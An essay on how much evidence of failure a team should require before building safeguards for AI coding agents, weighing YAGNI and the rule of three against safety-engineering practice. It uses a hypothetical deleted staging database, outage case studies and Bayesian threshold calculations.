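# How much evidence to require before building safety tools for AI agents

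## The decision and the two rules people use for it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or call other services, then chooses its next step based on the results. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that can "chat and invoke external behavior in a loop". Programmers have recently begun to call the software around the model a harness, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) defines the terms as "Agent = Model + Harness". A more general name for this software is agent infrastructure. It includes the agent's permissions and credentials, logs, monitors, test environments, and sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems.

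Safety tooling is meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful failures. A safeguard may be a program or just a procedure that people follow. Either kind costs money and usually slows the agent down, and on most days nothing happens that would justify it. So a team has to decide how much evidence of a failure it requires before adding a safeguard, which is its evidence threshold. It might require one accident, two accidents, an accident at another company, or only a good argument that an accident could happen. Software developers and safety engineers each have a rule of thumb that bears on this decision, and the two rules conflict.

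### One deleted database

Suppose a software team's coding agent has deleted a staging database, part of a copy of the live system that engineers use to test changes before release. This has happened once, no customers noticed, and the engineers restored the data from a backup in an afternoon. One of them now proposes a check that would screen every command the agent issues and hold destructive ones until a person approves them. Building and maintaining it would cost $100,000.

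A colleague who follows lean software practice would advise against building a check for now. One deletion is weak evidence of a need, the team has paying work to do, and a check designed around a single accident may well target the wrong commands. A safety engineer would start by asking what else the same agent could have deleted. If its credentials also give it access to the production database, then losing the customer records stored there is already a hazard, even though it has never happened.

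Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose the agent had completed 10,000 runs over ten weeks when the deletion occurred. Those runs are the exposure, the number of times the failure could have occurred. In other fields, exposure might be measured in flights or hours of operation. A recurrence would be another deletion of the same kind. This team may have seen one deletion, its company four and the industry dozens, so the count depends on whose agents are included. Severity is the size of the loss, including whether anyone can undo it. It is low for a staging database with a backup and high for a production database without one. Lead time is the time from the decision to build the check until the check works. If that takes eight weeks and the agent keeps running at the same rate, it will complete another 8,000 runs without the check.

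### "You aren't gonna need it"

The best-known rule on the lean side is YAGNI, short for "You aren't gonna need it". It came out of Extreme Programming, a 1990s method of building software in small steps and redesigning it along the way. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to C3, a payroll project at Chrysler, where Chet Hendrickson kept proposing capabilities the system would soon need and Kent Beck gave the same reply each time. Beck, in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, remembers a single proposal. Hendrickson wanted to build the complicated version of something immediately because the simple one would be insufficient within three weeks, and Beck repeated the phrase until Hendrickson said "Oh" and walked off.

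The standard wording comes from Ron Jeffries, a third member of the project, in *You're NOT gonna need it!*: "Always implement things when you actually need them ..." In his example, a programmer needs a method that reads a variable and is tempted to write the method that changes it too. Jeffries says she should resist, partly because unused code makes more work for everyone who later has to read it.

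Beck treats the rule as one about timing. He writes, "If you need it, build it," and considers building structure too soon as risky as building it too late. In Fowler's example, an insurance start-up knows that in six months it will have to price the risk of piracy, and the software will take two months to write, so the team should begin in four months (he leaves out any margin for delay). This calculation depends on knowing when the feature is due, but nobody can say when an agent will next delete a database. The need for a check becomes certain only when the next deletion happens, which is too late to prevent it. A team that strictly applies YAGNI to safeguards therefore accepts the first loss of every kind before building a check against it.

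YAGNI was probably not meant to apply that broadly. Fowler limits it to "presumptive features", meaning code for a feature that users cannot yet use. The proposed check does not fit that description well, because it would run on every command from its first day. But it would also add complexity now to handle an event that may never happen, which is the kind of complexity Fowler objects to. He exempts work that keeps software easy to change, such as automated tests, and warns that without such practices YAGNI turns "from a beneficial practice into a curse".

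Programmers raised the question of safeguards early, while they were still debating the rule on the C2 wiki page *You Arent Gonna Need It*. When Jeffries reported that the C3 engineers routinely removed any method that no other code used, Andrew Cates asked whether they also gave up backups after a while without a crash. Beck came close to answering him in the same discussion. If he were writing code to identify leap years and knew from past trouble about the awkward cases, he would write tests for all of them before calling the task finished. If he only suspected such cases, he would do the research first. YAGNI, he wrote, is not the same as "forgetting experience". On that reading, a programmer may guard against a failure that has not yet occurred in her own code, provided it belongs to today's task.

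Others have listed exceptions to the rule. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs* (short for "probably are gonna need its"), would override it when adding something later takes far more work than adding it early. One example is a kill switch that forces people off an old version of a mobile app, because a developer cannot add one to copies that users have already installed.

The evidence for YAGNI is the experience of people who write features. A contributor to the C2 wiki claimed that in two years on C3 the team had never wished it had added functionality early. A reader objected that C3 had not turned out so well. Fowler grants that the rule sometimes leaves a team with a change that takes much more work than it would have earlier, but he thinks such cases are rare and that people remember them too well. He may be right about features. But his examples are pricing modules and text highlighting, where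 a wrong guess leads to some rework, and they give little reason to expect the rule to work as well for software that exists to prevent accidents.

### The rule of three

The habit of waiting for a repetition comes from refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. In *Refactoring*, Fowler passes on a guideline from Don Roberts called *The Rule of Three*. The first time you do something, you just do it. The second time, "you wince at the duplication" but duplicate anyway. The third time, you refactor, usually by pulling the repeated code into one general piece.

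Roberts and Johnson, in *Evolving Frameworks*, advise building three applications, each a little more different from the last, before writing a framework, a reusable skeleton for a family of programs. They argue that people find the right abstraction by comparing concrete cases and rarely find it from just one. More examples would make the framework more general, but a team that waits for too many never finishes it. They present their advice as a special case of an older Rule of Three, which they credit to a 1988 work by Tracz. Seemann (2014), in *Why DRY*, says that programmers who generalise too soon write a shared helper function, discover that the cases vary in a way they had not expected, and then add one parameter after another. He considers the chance to gather more facts the most important reason to wait.

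Part of this applies to the staging database. After a single deletion, the team cannot tell whether the problem lies in shell commands, database scripts or calls to a cloud provider, and a check built for one of these leaves the others open. But waiting for more examples does more harm here. Roberts and Johnson say that each of the three applications should pay for its own development, so the programmer collects her examples while doing work that somebody wanted anyway. For the team, each further example is another loss, and the third deletion could be worse than the first.

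Roberts and Johnson also say that people who have built the same kind of application many times may design a framework at once, because they already have their examples. Similarly, a team running agents could count deletions described in other companies' incident reports as its second and third examples.

### Lean production at Toyota

Lean software development is named after lean production, the term outside researchers gave to Toyota's way of making cars. YAGNI comes from Extreme Programming, but both discourage work done ahead of demand. Of the two pillars Toyota describes in its system, just-in-time is the one that resembles YAGNI. Each stage of production makes only what the next stage needs, when it needs it and in the amount it needs.

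The second pillar, jidoka, deals with defects. Toyota translates it loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops itself, and a worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line. Toyota traces the idea to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the wider Toyota Group. One was a power loom with a device, developed in 1896, that stopped the machine when a weft thread broke. According to Toyota's *Jidoka* guide, workers may halt production when they notice "anything suspicious", and staff then examine the process that caused the problem so that it cannot recur. The factory also uses mistake-proofing. Toyota's *Poka-yoke* guide gives the example of a jig that holds a part only in the correct arrangement.

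By that standard, the evidence threshold for the staging database is at most one deletion. The team would stop the agent, find out how it was able to delete the database, and change the setup before letting it run again. A credential that cannot delete anything would be the counterpart of the jig. However, Toyota's engineers first do the work by hand until they can tell normal from abnormal, and only then build the detection into the equipment, which is close to Roberts and Johnson's reason for wanting several examples. Even so, lean production doesn't justify waiting for a second failure, because Toyota's practice of waiting until something is needed applies to inventory, not to fixing defects.

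### The safety rule

Safety engineers list what could go wrong, rate how bad each failure would be, and act on the worst first, whether or not it has happened. The US military developed one version, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in the 1940s. The *FMEA* guide from ASQ, an association of quality professionals, covers failures "potential or actual" and ranks them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, directs engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risk, from design through to disposal. The amended edition now in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), has the same aim.

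Past failures inform this work but are not required for it. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told a defence industry conference that analysts using the standard prefer data on failure rates when they have it and use qualitative judgement when they do not. A low probability alone also cannot take a catastrophic hazard off the list. In the standard's risk matrix, which appears in slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, a catastrophic hazard that engineers judge "improbable" still rates as a medium risk. Only hazards with negligible consequences rate as "low".

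None of this commits the team to spending $100,000. Writing the list may show that the team can remove the worst hazard in an afternoon by taking away the agent's production credentials, which may make the check a much lower priority. A lean programmer would also see a weakness in the method, because a team can imagine far more failures than it can afford to prevent. ASQ concedes that users often lack the data to make their ratings reliable, and that the method does not assess whether an action is worth its cost.

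### Thresholds that agent builders already use

Several writers on building with AI models have recommended evidence thresholds, though they don't use that term. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, tell developers to write automated checks of a model's output "for errors you discover, not errors you imagine", because a language model can fail in more ways than anyone can anticipate. They make an exception when the developer knows exactly what success looks like, as with an instruction never to mention competitors, and they recommend a cost-benefit analysis before every check. Böckeler recommends improving the controls on a coding agent whenever an issue "happens multiple times".

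The first time Hashimoto finds that an agent has made a particular mistake, he engineers a fix so that it never makes that mistake again. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) adopts the same principle and applies it to a case very like the staging database, in which the agent runs a destructive command and the developer adds a hook, a small program that intercepts commands, to block that command from then on.

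The difference between acting after one mistake and waiting for several is probably partly due to cost. Many of Hashimoto's fixes are a single line in an instruction file or a short script. A fix that takes ten minutes needs little evidence, but the check on destructive commands costs $100,000.

### What the choice turns on

For the team with the deleted database, the choice depends on six quantities: cost, failure rate, severity, detection, lead time and reversibility. The cost is the $100,000 plus the delays and false alarms the check causes for the engineers. The failure rate so far is one in 10,000 runs, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single event.

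Severity can outweigh both. If each staging deletion wastes $5,000 of work, the check has to prevent twenty of them to recover its $100,000 cost. If losing the production database would cost $2 million, the check breaks even if there is a 5 per cent chance of that loss over its life. These calculations assume that the check catches every deletion.

Detection therefore matters for two reasons. The check may miss a destructive command, and the team may have missed earlier failures. Böckeler asks whether sensors that never fire are a sign of high quality or of inadequate detection, and the same doubt applies to the team's belief that the agent has deleted something only once. Lead time determines how many runs go unprotected after the team changes its mind and orders the check, 8,000 in this case. Reversibility applies to the decision as well as to the damage, because the team can put off the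 check today and order it next month, unless the agent has destroyed something by then that no backup can restore.

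## What it costs to build a safeguard early or late

The team with the deleted staging database would pay more than $100,000 for its check on destructive commands. Fowler divides the cost of building a feature before anyone needs it into four parts. The cost of build is the analysis, programming and testing, all of it wasted if the need never arises. The cost of delay is the income the team loses while its programmers work on this feature instead of another. In the insurance example, writing the piracy software first delays the revenue from storm insurance by two months. The cost of carry is the extra time every later change takes because the added code makes the program more complex. The cost of repair arises when the team predicted the need correctly but built the feature wrongly, and has to redo it or work around it.

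The cost of running a safeguard is the easiest to forget and may be the largest. Suppose the check holds one run in ten for approval, and each approval takes an engineer five minutes. At 1,000 runs a week, that is about eight hours of work a week, or some $43,000 a year at $100 an hour, assuming the engineers keep reading what they approve. Staging deletions, at one in 10,000 runs and $5,000 each, cost about $26,000 a year, so a check that prevented only those would lose money even if the software were free. A narrower check that held one run in a hundred would take only $4,300 of engineers' time a year. The wider check makes sense only if it also protects the production database. Preventing a $2 million loss that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year would save an expected $20,000 a year. That would cover the $17,000 gap between the cost of approvals and the savings from preventing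 staging deletions, but not the cost of building the check.

### How often planned improvements help

Fowler puts the odds that a team is building an unnecessary feature at two thirds or more. He bases this on *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, by Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, which reports on controlled experiments that tested changes to websites and services by giving the new version to a random share of users. About a third of the ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, 80 to 90 per cent of ideas failed. Planners also underestimate good ideas. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on such experiments, describes a change to the way Bing displays ads that Microsoft put off for months, though it took one engineer only a few days and was worth over $100 million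 a year.

These results apply only loosely to safeguards, because web experiments measure frequent events, such as clicks, and the accidents that safeguards prevent are often rare. In 10,000 runs with the check and 10,000 without, the team would expect no deletions in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The only clear finding would be that the check slows people down. By that criterion, most working safeguards against rare accidents would count as failed ideas. The results still give a reason to distrust any confident guess about which command will do the damage next time, and a check built on a wrong guess would need to be repaired.

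### Speculative structure when code is cheap

AI models have greatly reduced the cost of build. In *Writing code is cheap now*, a guide chapter from February 2026, Willison says that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, and that many engineering habits developed around that constraint. If YAGNI were one of those habits, it would now be out of date.

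Beck argued in 2026 that programmers still shouldn't build structure before a feature needs it, even when code is free. Most of his article is a text that an AI model generated at his request, addressed to future models, because he had found that models did not understand this rule. According to the text, the problem was always this "speculative structure", not the typing. Programmers who build it commit themselves on a guess, so they lose the option of building the right thing once they know what that is. They also spend money sooner and ship the feature that earns money later, which costs them something even when the guess is right. Free code solves neither problem. It only makes the mistake easier to make, and the programmers understand the result less well because they didn't write it.

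The argument about options assumes that the owner loses nothing by waiting. In finance, it is best not to exercise a call option early if the share pays no dividend, but a large enough dividend can make early exercise worthwhile. Delaying a safeguard is like missing a dividend, because accidents it would have prevented still happen, whereas delaying a feature that nobody needs yet loses nothing. Delay does save some money, but not much in this case. At 10 per cent interest, putting off a $100,000 expense for a year saves about $9,000, roughly a third of what the staging deletions cost in that time.

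Beck's argument about wrong guesses is stronger. Even if an AI model writes the check in a day, the engineers still spend eight hours a week on approvals, and someone still has to know which commands the check lets through. Willison also keeps YAGNI, and thinks good code still takes much more work to produce than code in general. But he suggests that when a developer feels something isn't worth building, she should send the prompt anyway, since at worst she finds ten minutes later that it wasn't worth the tokens. The two positions are compatible if she is willing to throw the draft away. The team could have a model write a rough version of the check, run it over last month's commands to see how many it would have held, and delete it the same afternoon.

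### Safeguards that caused outages

Fowler's cost of carry leaves out the risk that new code will crash the systems it runs on. Security software can do this, as CrowdStrike's did to its customers in July 2024. The company's Falcon software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Falcon looks for attacks using detection rules that CrowdStrike regularly updates. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that evaluated these rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the early rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. On 19 July a new rule required the 21st value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list.

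Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million each. CrowdStrike had not taken two ordinary precautions. Its Falcon software did not check that a value existed before reading it, and the company did not release rule files in stages.

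Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two such outages within three weeks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to a file used by its bot detection software. The software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200, so the longer file made it fail, which took core traffic down for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019. The remedies it announced included enabling more global kill switches.

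The second outage began on 5 December, when Cloudflare's engineers were changing their firewall to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned it off with a kill switch that they had never applied to that type of rule. Using the switch triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For 25 minutes, errors affected customers who account for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

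These losses leave out the attacks that the products stopped, so they don't show that customers would have been better off without the products. But they are large enough that an estimate of a safeguard's cost should include them. In all three cases, a change to a security component reached a whole fleet of machines without a staged release to catch the error. The team's check would also be a shared component, because every command would pass through it. If it crashes, it could block every command and stop the agent's work, or let every command through and leave the agent unguarded, possibly without anyone knowing. After November, Cloudflare began changing much of its software to return to a known good state or let traffic pass when a file is corrupt. That is sensible for a website, but a team with an unprotected production database might prefer to block commands. Either way, the team can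 apply the check to a few per cent of runs first, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Many engineers believe that the longer a fault stays in a system, the more it costs to fix. A well-known chart in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) shows the cost rising a hundredfold in large projects before delivery. If the cost of adding a safeguard rose the same way, the team should build its check immediately.

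Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind this belief and found that nearly every citation led to Boehm's book or related works. A 2004 table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used data from real projects. They then tested the belief themselves on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using a database of 47,376 defect logs. Developers had recorded when each defect entered the software, when they removed it, and how long the work took. A typical coding error took 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in unit testing.

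The study's data stop before delivery, so they include no repairs to software that customers were already using. All the projects followed the Team Software Process, a method that emphasizes finding defects early and came from the employer of two of the researchers. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. Menzies and colleagues did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and they concede that the old effect may still hold in very large systems or in basic architecture. They also measured only developers' time, which leaves out the damage a defect does before it is fixed. Changing an agent's permissions may take ten minutes whether it happens before or after the agent destroys the customer database, but the data are lost only in the second case.

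The result does weaken one argument for building the check now, because it gives no reason to think that a $100,000 check will cost $1 million next year. Stannard warns in *Beware the Long 'YAGNI'* that an online shop that puts off designing for several payment providers will pay 100 times as much later, but he gives no data, and the study found nothing close to that ratio. Beck's article similarly calls an expensive retrofit "itself a prediction". It is easier to accept Stannard's other suggestion, that anyone who says "you aren't gonna need it" should add an expiry date, such as "within the next two years".

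### What cannot be added later

It is safe to predict that some features will be needed. Plant's *YAGNI exceptions* lists logs, timestamps, and version numbers in file formats and protocols. In response, Willison wrote his own list of "probably are gonna need its", which adds the mobile kill switch and detailed records of the requests an application receives. Kaplan-Moss's *Probably Are Gonna Need It* extends the idea to security, with audit trails, separate and restricted tools for staff, a way to end users' login sessions, and controls against harassment. He calls it "highly unethical" to wait for an attack before dealing with abuse on a social platform.

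These safeguards all take little work at the start and a great deal later, when adding them is sometimes impossible. A log captures information that exists only at the moment of the event, so a log switched on today cannot record last month. A version number, like the kill switch, has to be in the software before it ships. Staff permissions are hard to narrow because people come to depend on them. Kaplan-Moss describes admin tools that gain functions as a company grows, until hundreds or thousands of employees have access and one stolen password is enough to download sensitive data or transfer money.

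How little work a safeguard takes at the start is just as important. Willison estimates that, with the right tooling, an item on his list can take an hour or less at the start of a project, compared with weeks or months in an existing one. He has second thoughts about one item, a page for running database queries, because it would not be particularly hard to add later. Kaplan-Moss warns against spending too much on security before a product has customers. All three writers rely on experience rather than measurement, and some of their items are debatable. The case for logs hardly needs measurement, though. Plant argues that you can always throw data away, but "if you never collected it, it's gone forever". He makes an exception for personal and other sensitive data. A team logging its agents should take that exception seriously, because commands can contain passwords and customer records.

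The team might need two days to set up a log of every command the agent issues, with the time and the credential used. From then on, the team could see whether the agent makes deletions that nobody notices and how many runs a given check would hold. The $43,000 figure rests on a guess at that number of runs. The log should be somewhere the agent cannot write to. Kaplan-Moss recommends sending logs to an outside service so that an attacker who takes over the application can't erase them, and this also protects them from a careless agent. Giving the agent its own narrow credentials is also easier now than it would be in a year, once dozens of scripts rely on the broad ones.

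### Lead time

The time a safeguard takes to build affects when to start because the team doesn't know the failure rate, and the rate can change. A team that waits is counting on being able to respond if it learns that the danger is greater than it thought, and the longer the safeguard takes to build, the less valuable that response is. If the rate were constant and known, build time would not affect when to start, because each week of delay would add one week of losses whether the safeguard took two days to build or a year.

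In the running example, the agent deletes a staging database about once every ten weeks. Suppose a new model or wider permissions raise the rate to once a week, and the team starts building a safeguard as soon as it notices the increase. The table shows how many deletions to expect while the team builds it, at a cost of $5,000 each.

| Time to build | Deletions at the old rate | Deletions at the new rate | Loss at the new rate |
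|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 0.03 | 0.3 | $1,400 |
| Eight weeks | 0.8 | 8 | $40,000 |
| One year | 5.2 | 52 | $260,000 |

A team can therefore wait much longer for evidence before building a tool that takes two days than before building one that takes a year. If the team waits for proof that it needs the two-day tool, it loses little beyond the failures that provided the proof. With the one-year tool, most of the losses come while the team is building it, after everyone has agreed that it is necessary.

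The team could also stop the agent until the safeguard is ready, which replaces the cost of deletions with the cost of idle time. If the agent's work is worth $10,000 a week, a two-day pause costs about $3,000 and an eight-week pause costs $80,000, twice the loss from letting it run. The eight-week pause is still the better choice if one of those eight deletions could affect the production database.

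After its outage on 18 November, Cloudflare started work to prevent a single update from disrupting its whole network. It had not finished when a second outage happened on 5 December, and it believed the completed work would have reduced the damage. It then froze all changes to its network until better rollback systems were in place. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of the project on 1 May, 164 days after the first outage and 147 after the second. Cloudflare says the project took "two and a bit quarters" of intensive engineering.

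Even a small fix can take weeks to reach every affected machine. CrowdStrike added the missing check on list length six days after its crash, but planned to make it available for all affected versions of Falcon only on day 21. A further check on the rule files was due on day 31. As a quick, narrow measure in the meantime, the company blocked the kind of rule that had caused the crash.

Sometimes a team knows when it will need a safeguard, because it decides when to give the agent access to production. If it plans to do so in 26 weeks and the check takes eight weeks to build, Fowler's subtraction gives week 18 as the latest start, less a margin for overruns. If the check is late, the team can postpone the access. The team can also shorten the lead time by building only the slow part now, which is a small program that every command passes through. The log already needs this program. Once it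 is running reliably, adding a rule that blocks a particular command might take an afternoon, and the team can choose the rules after it has seen what the agent does.

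## What a count of past failures can show

With one deletion in 10,000 runs, the standard 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from one in 1,800 runs to one in 400,000. At 1,000 runs a week, that is anywhere from about 29 deletions a year to one every eight years. More deletions would narrow the range, but whether the team needs that before it builds the check depends on how much harm each failure does.

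### A threshold that depends on severity

The rule below is an illustration with invented figures, and no standard prescribes it. It assumes that failures arrive independently, at a constant average rate that the team doesn't know. The team starts with a rough belief about that rate, called a prior, and updates it as failures occur. A convenient prior is the gamma distribution. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like an imaginary record of *a* failures in *b* years, so the starting estimate is *a*/*b* failures a year.

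When the team observes n real failures in t years, it adds them to the imaginary record, and its estimate becomes

(a + n) / (b + t) failures a year.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives this from Bayes' theorem. The prior assigns each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). The chance of seeing n failures in t years at that rate is proportional to λ^n · e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b.

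Building the safeguard pays if the losses it should prevent exceed its cost. Those losses are the expected failure rate, times the number of years the safeguard will be in use (H), times the loss per failure (L), times the share of failures it prevents (e). With C for the cost, the condition is

(a + n) / (b + t) × H × L × e > C.

Solving for n gives the number of failures the team should require:

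N = C(b + t) / (HLe) − a, rounded up.

Suppose the team begins with a = 0.5 and b = 2 years, so it expects one failure every four years. It has watched the agent for one year. The check costs $100,000, will be used for two years and prevents 80 per cent of failures.

| Loss per failure | N before rounding | Failures required |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 8.9 | 9 |
| $60,000 | 2.6 | 3 |
| $200,000 | 0.4 | 1 |
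| $1 million | −0.3 | None |

"Wait for three" and "act before the first" therefore come from the same rule, applied to different losses. With these figures, waiting for three failures is right only if each one costs between about $54,000 and $75,000. If a failure costs more than $375,000, the team should build the check before seeing one.

The required count also rises with the length of time observed. At $200,000 a failure, one failure in the first year justifies the check, but one in three years does not. Running costs raise the count too. If approvals take $43,000 of engineers' time a year, the check costs $186,000 in total over two years, and the counts in the table become 17, 6, 2 and 0.

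L is the hardest figure to get right because it has to be an average over every failure the check might prevent, including kinds the team hasn't seen. At $5,000 for each staging deletion, the rule requires 37 deletions in a year. If one deletion in fifty would hit the production database and cost $2 million, the average loss is about $45,000 and the rule requires four. The agent currently causes about five deletions a year, so this one assumption determines whether the team should build the check. The team can't realistically collect enough staging deletions to learn whether the fraction is one in fifty or one in five hundred.

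The rule also compares building now only with never building, so it leaves out anything the team might gain by waiting to learn more. And it counts only the failures that somebody noticed.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

People who agree on every loss can still get very different answers from the formula if their priors differ. The next table changes only the prior and gives the number of failures required for each loss.

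| Belief before any data | $20,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 failures in 2 years (as above) | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Same average, held loosely (0.05 in 0.2 years) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same average, held firmly (5 in 20 years) | 61 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimistic (0.5 in 20 years) | 66 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Every rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows start from the same estimate of one failure every four years but differ in how readily the team would change its mind. When a failure costs $20,000, that difference alone raises the number of failures required from 4 to 61. When a failure costs $1 million, the rows differ by only one failure, but that failure costs ten times as much as the check.

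A prior can also turn out to state a belief that the team doesn't really hold. Suppose the engineers put the chance of losing the production database at 1 per cent a year and hold that view firmly, as if they had seen half a failure in 50 years. Under the formula, the $100,000 check isn't justified until they have lost the database twice, at $2 million each time. That follows from holding the estimate so firmly that one loss would barely shift it, absurd as the result sounds. Most engineers would surely revise their estimate sharply after one loss, which means their prior is much looser. A prior equivalent to a tenth of a failure in ten years has the same average but would justify the check after one loss. To justify building it before any loss, the team would need either a higher estimate of the risk or a cheaper safeguard.

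So the formula can show a cautious engineer and a relaxed one whether they disagree about the rate, the loss or the cost, but it can't settle the disagreement. Often they will get the same answer anyway. At a loss of $200,000 per failure, the first two priors in the table both give a threshold of one failure.

### What a clean record proves

If the agent has never deleted anything, its clean runs still give the team some evidence about how often it fails. If p is the chance of failure in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would make such a record only 5 per cent likely. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

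Medical researchers call this the rule of three (unrelated to the refactoring guideline of the same name) and use it for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. If none of 300 patients had a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Onakpoya (2017) argues that investigators should report even very rare events, because a meta-analysis of several trials may reveal a pattern that no single trial can.

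For the team's agent, 10,000 clean runs would put the upper bound at 3 deletions per 10,000 runs. At 1,000 runs a week, that allows for as many as 16 deletions a year. The true rate is probably well below the bound, but ten weeks without a deletion can't rule out 16 a year, so they don't prove that the agent is safe.

By the same arithmetic, severe failures require a much longer record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent will destroy the production database no more than once a century, the team would need 300 years without such a loss. Running more agents in production wouldn't shorten the wait, because every extra run adds risk along with evidence.

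Littlewood and Strigini calculate how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep running. If the observer starts with every failure rate equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. Ten clean weeks therefore give an even chance of ten more. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. But a much more confident prediction would rest mostly on the prior. In their example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 clean hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million must have believed at the start that the chance was already 46 per cent, so the test added only four percentage points.

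### Failures too rare to measure

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because civil aircraft must meet a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to confirm a similar figure by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years,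 but they say the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

One possible alternative is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted line, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

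Common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose mean time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers dealt with its 40th to 130th failures. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same span, so each gain took more testing than the last. They also cite IBM data on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team that adds a safeguard after each failure will deal with its frequent failures fairly quickly and may then see a long quiet period. That period reflects real progress against common failures, but the team can learn very little from it about the many rare ones that remain, any of which could do serious damage.

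Few teams running agents need a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. The feasible limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, according to Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They complain that other writers wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, and add that cheaper computing has moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. By Butler and Finelli's figures, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days if a system receives only one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that doubts then shift to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

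### How drug regulators count

Medicine routinely uses a counting rule to decide which suspected side effects, reported by doctors and patients, deserve regulators' attention. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed three minimum criteria and tested them on the UK's Yellow Card database of such reports. A combination of drug and condition becomes a signal if it has at least three cases, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention the condition with the share for all drugs in the database. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce.

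Suppose a regulator has 200 reports on a new drug, and three of them are of liver failure. Liver failure appears in 0.3 per cent of reports on other drugs. The ratio is 5 and chi-squared is about 9.5, so the drug meets all three criteria. By chance alone, the regulator would expect 0.6 reports of liver failure. The probability of at least one such report would be 45 per cent, of at least two 12 per cent, and of at least three 2 per cent.

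The minimum count matters most for very rare conditions. If a condition appears in only 10 of every 100,000 reports on other drugs, one report among the new drug's 200 gives a ratio of 50 and easily passes the chi-squared test. That report might be a misdiagnosis. Requiring three reports keeps it from triggering a signal on its own, although there is no statistical reason to choose three over two or four. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that low thresholds produce many false alarms, which take reviewers' time away from real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of side effects. It also says that raising the required number of reports limits false alarms better than raising the required ratio.

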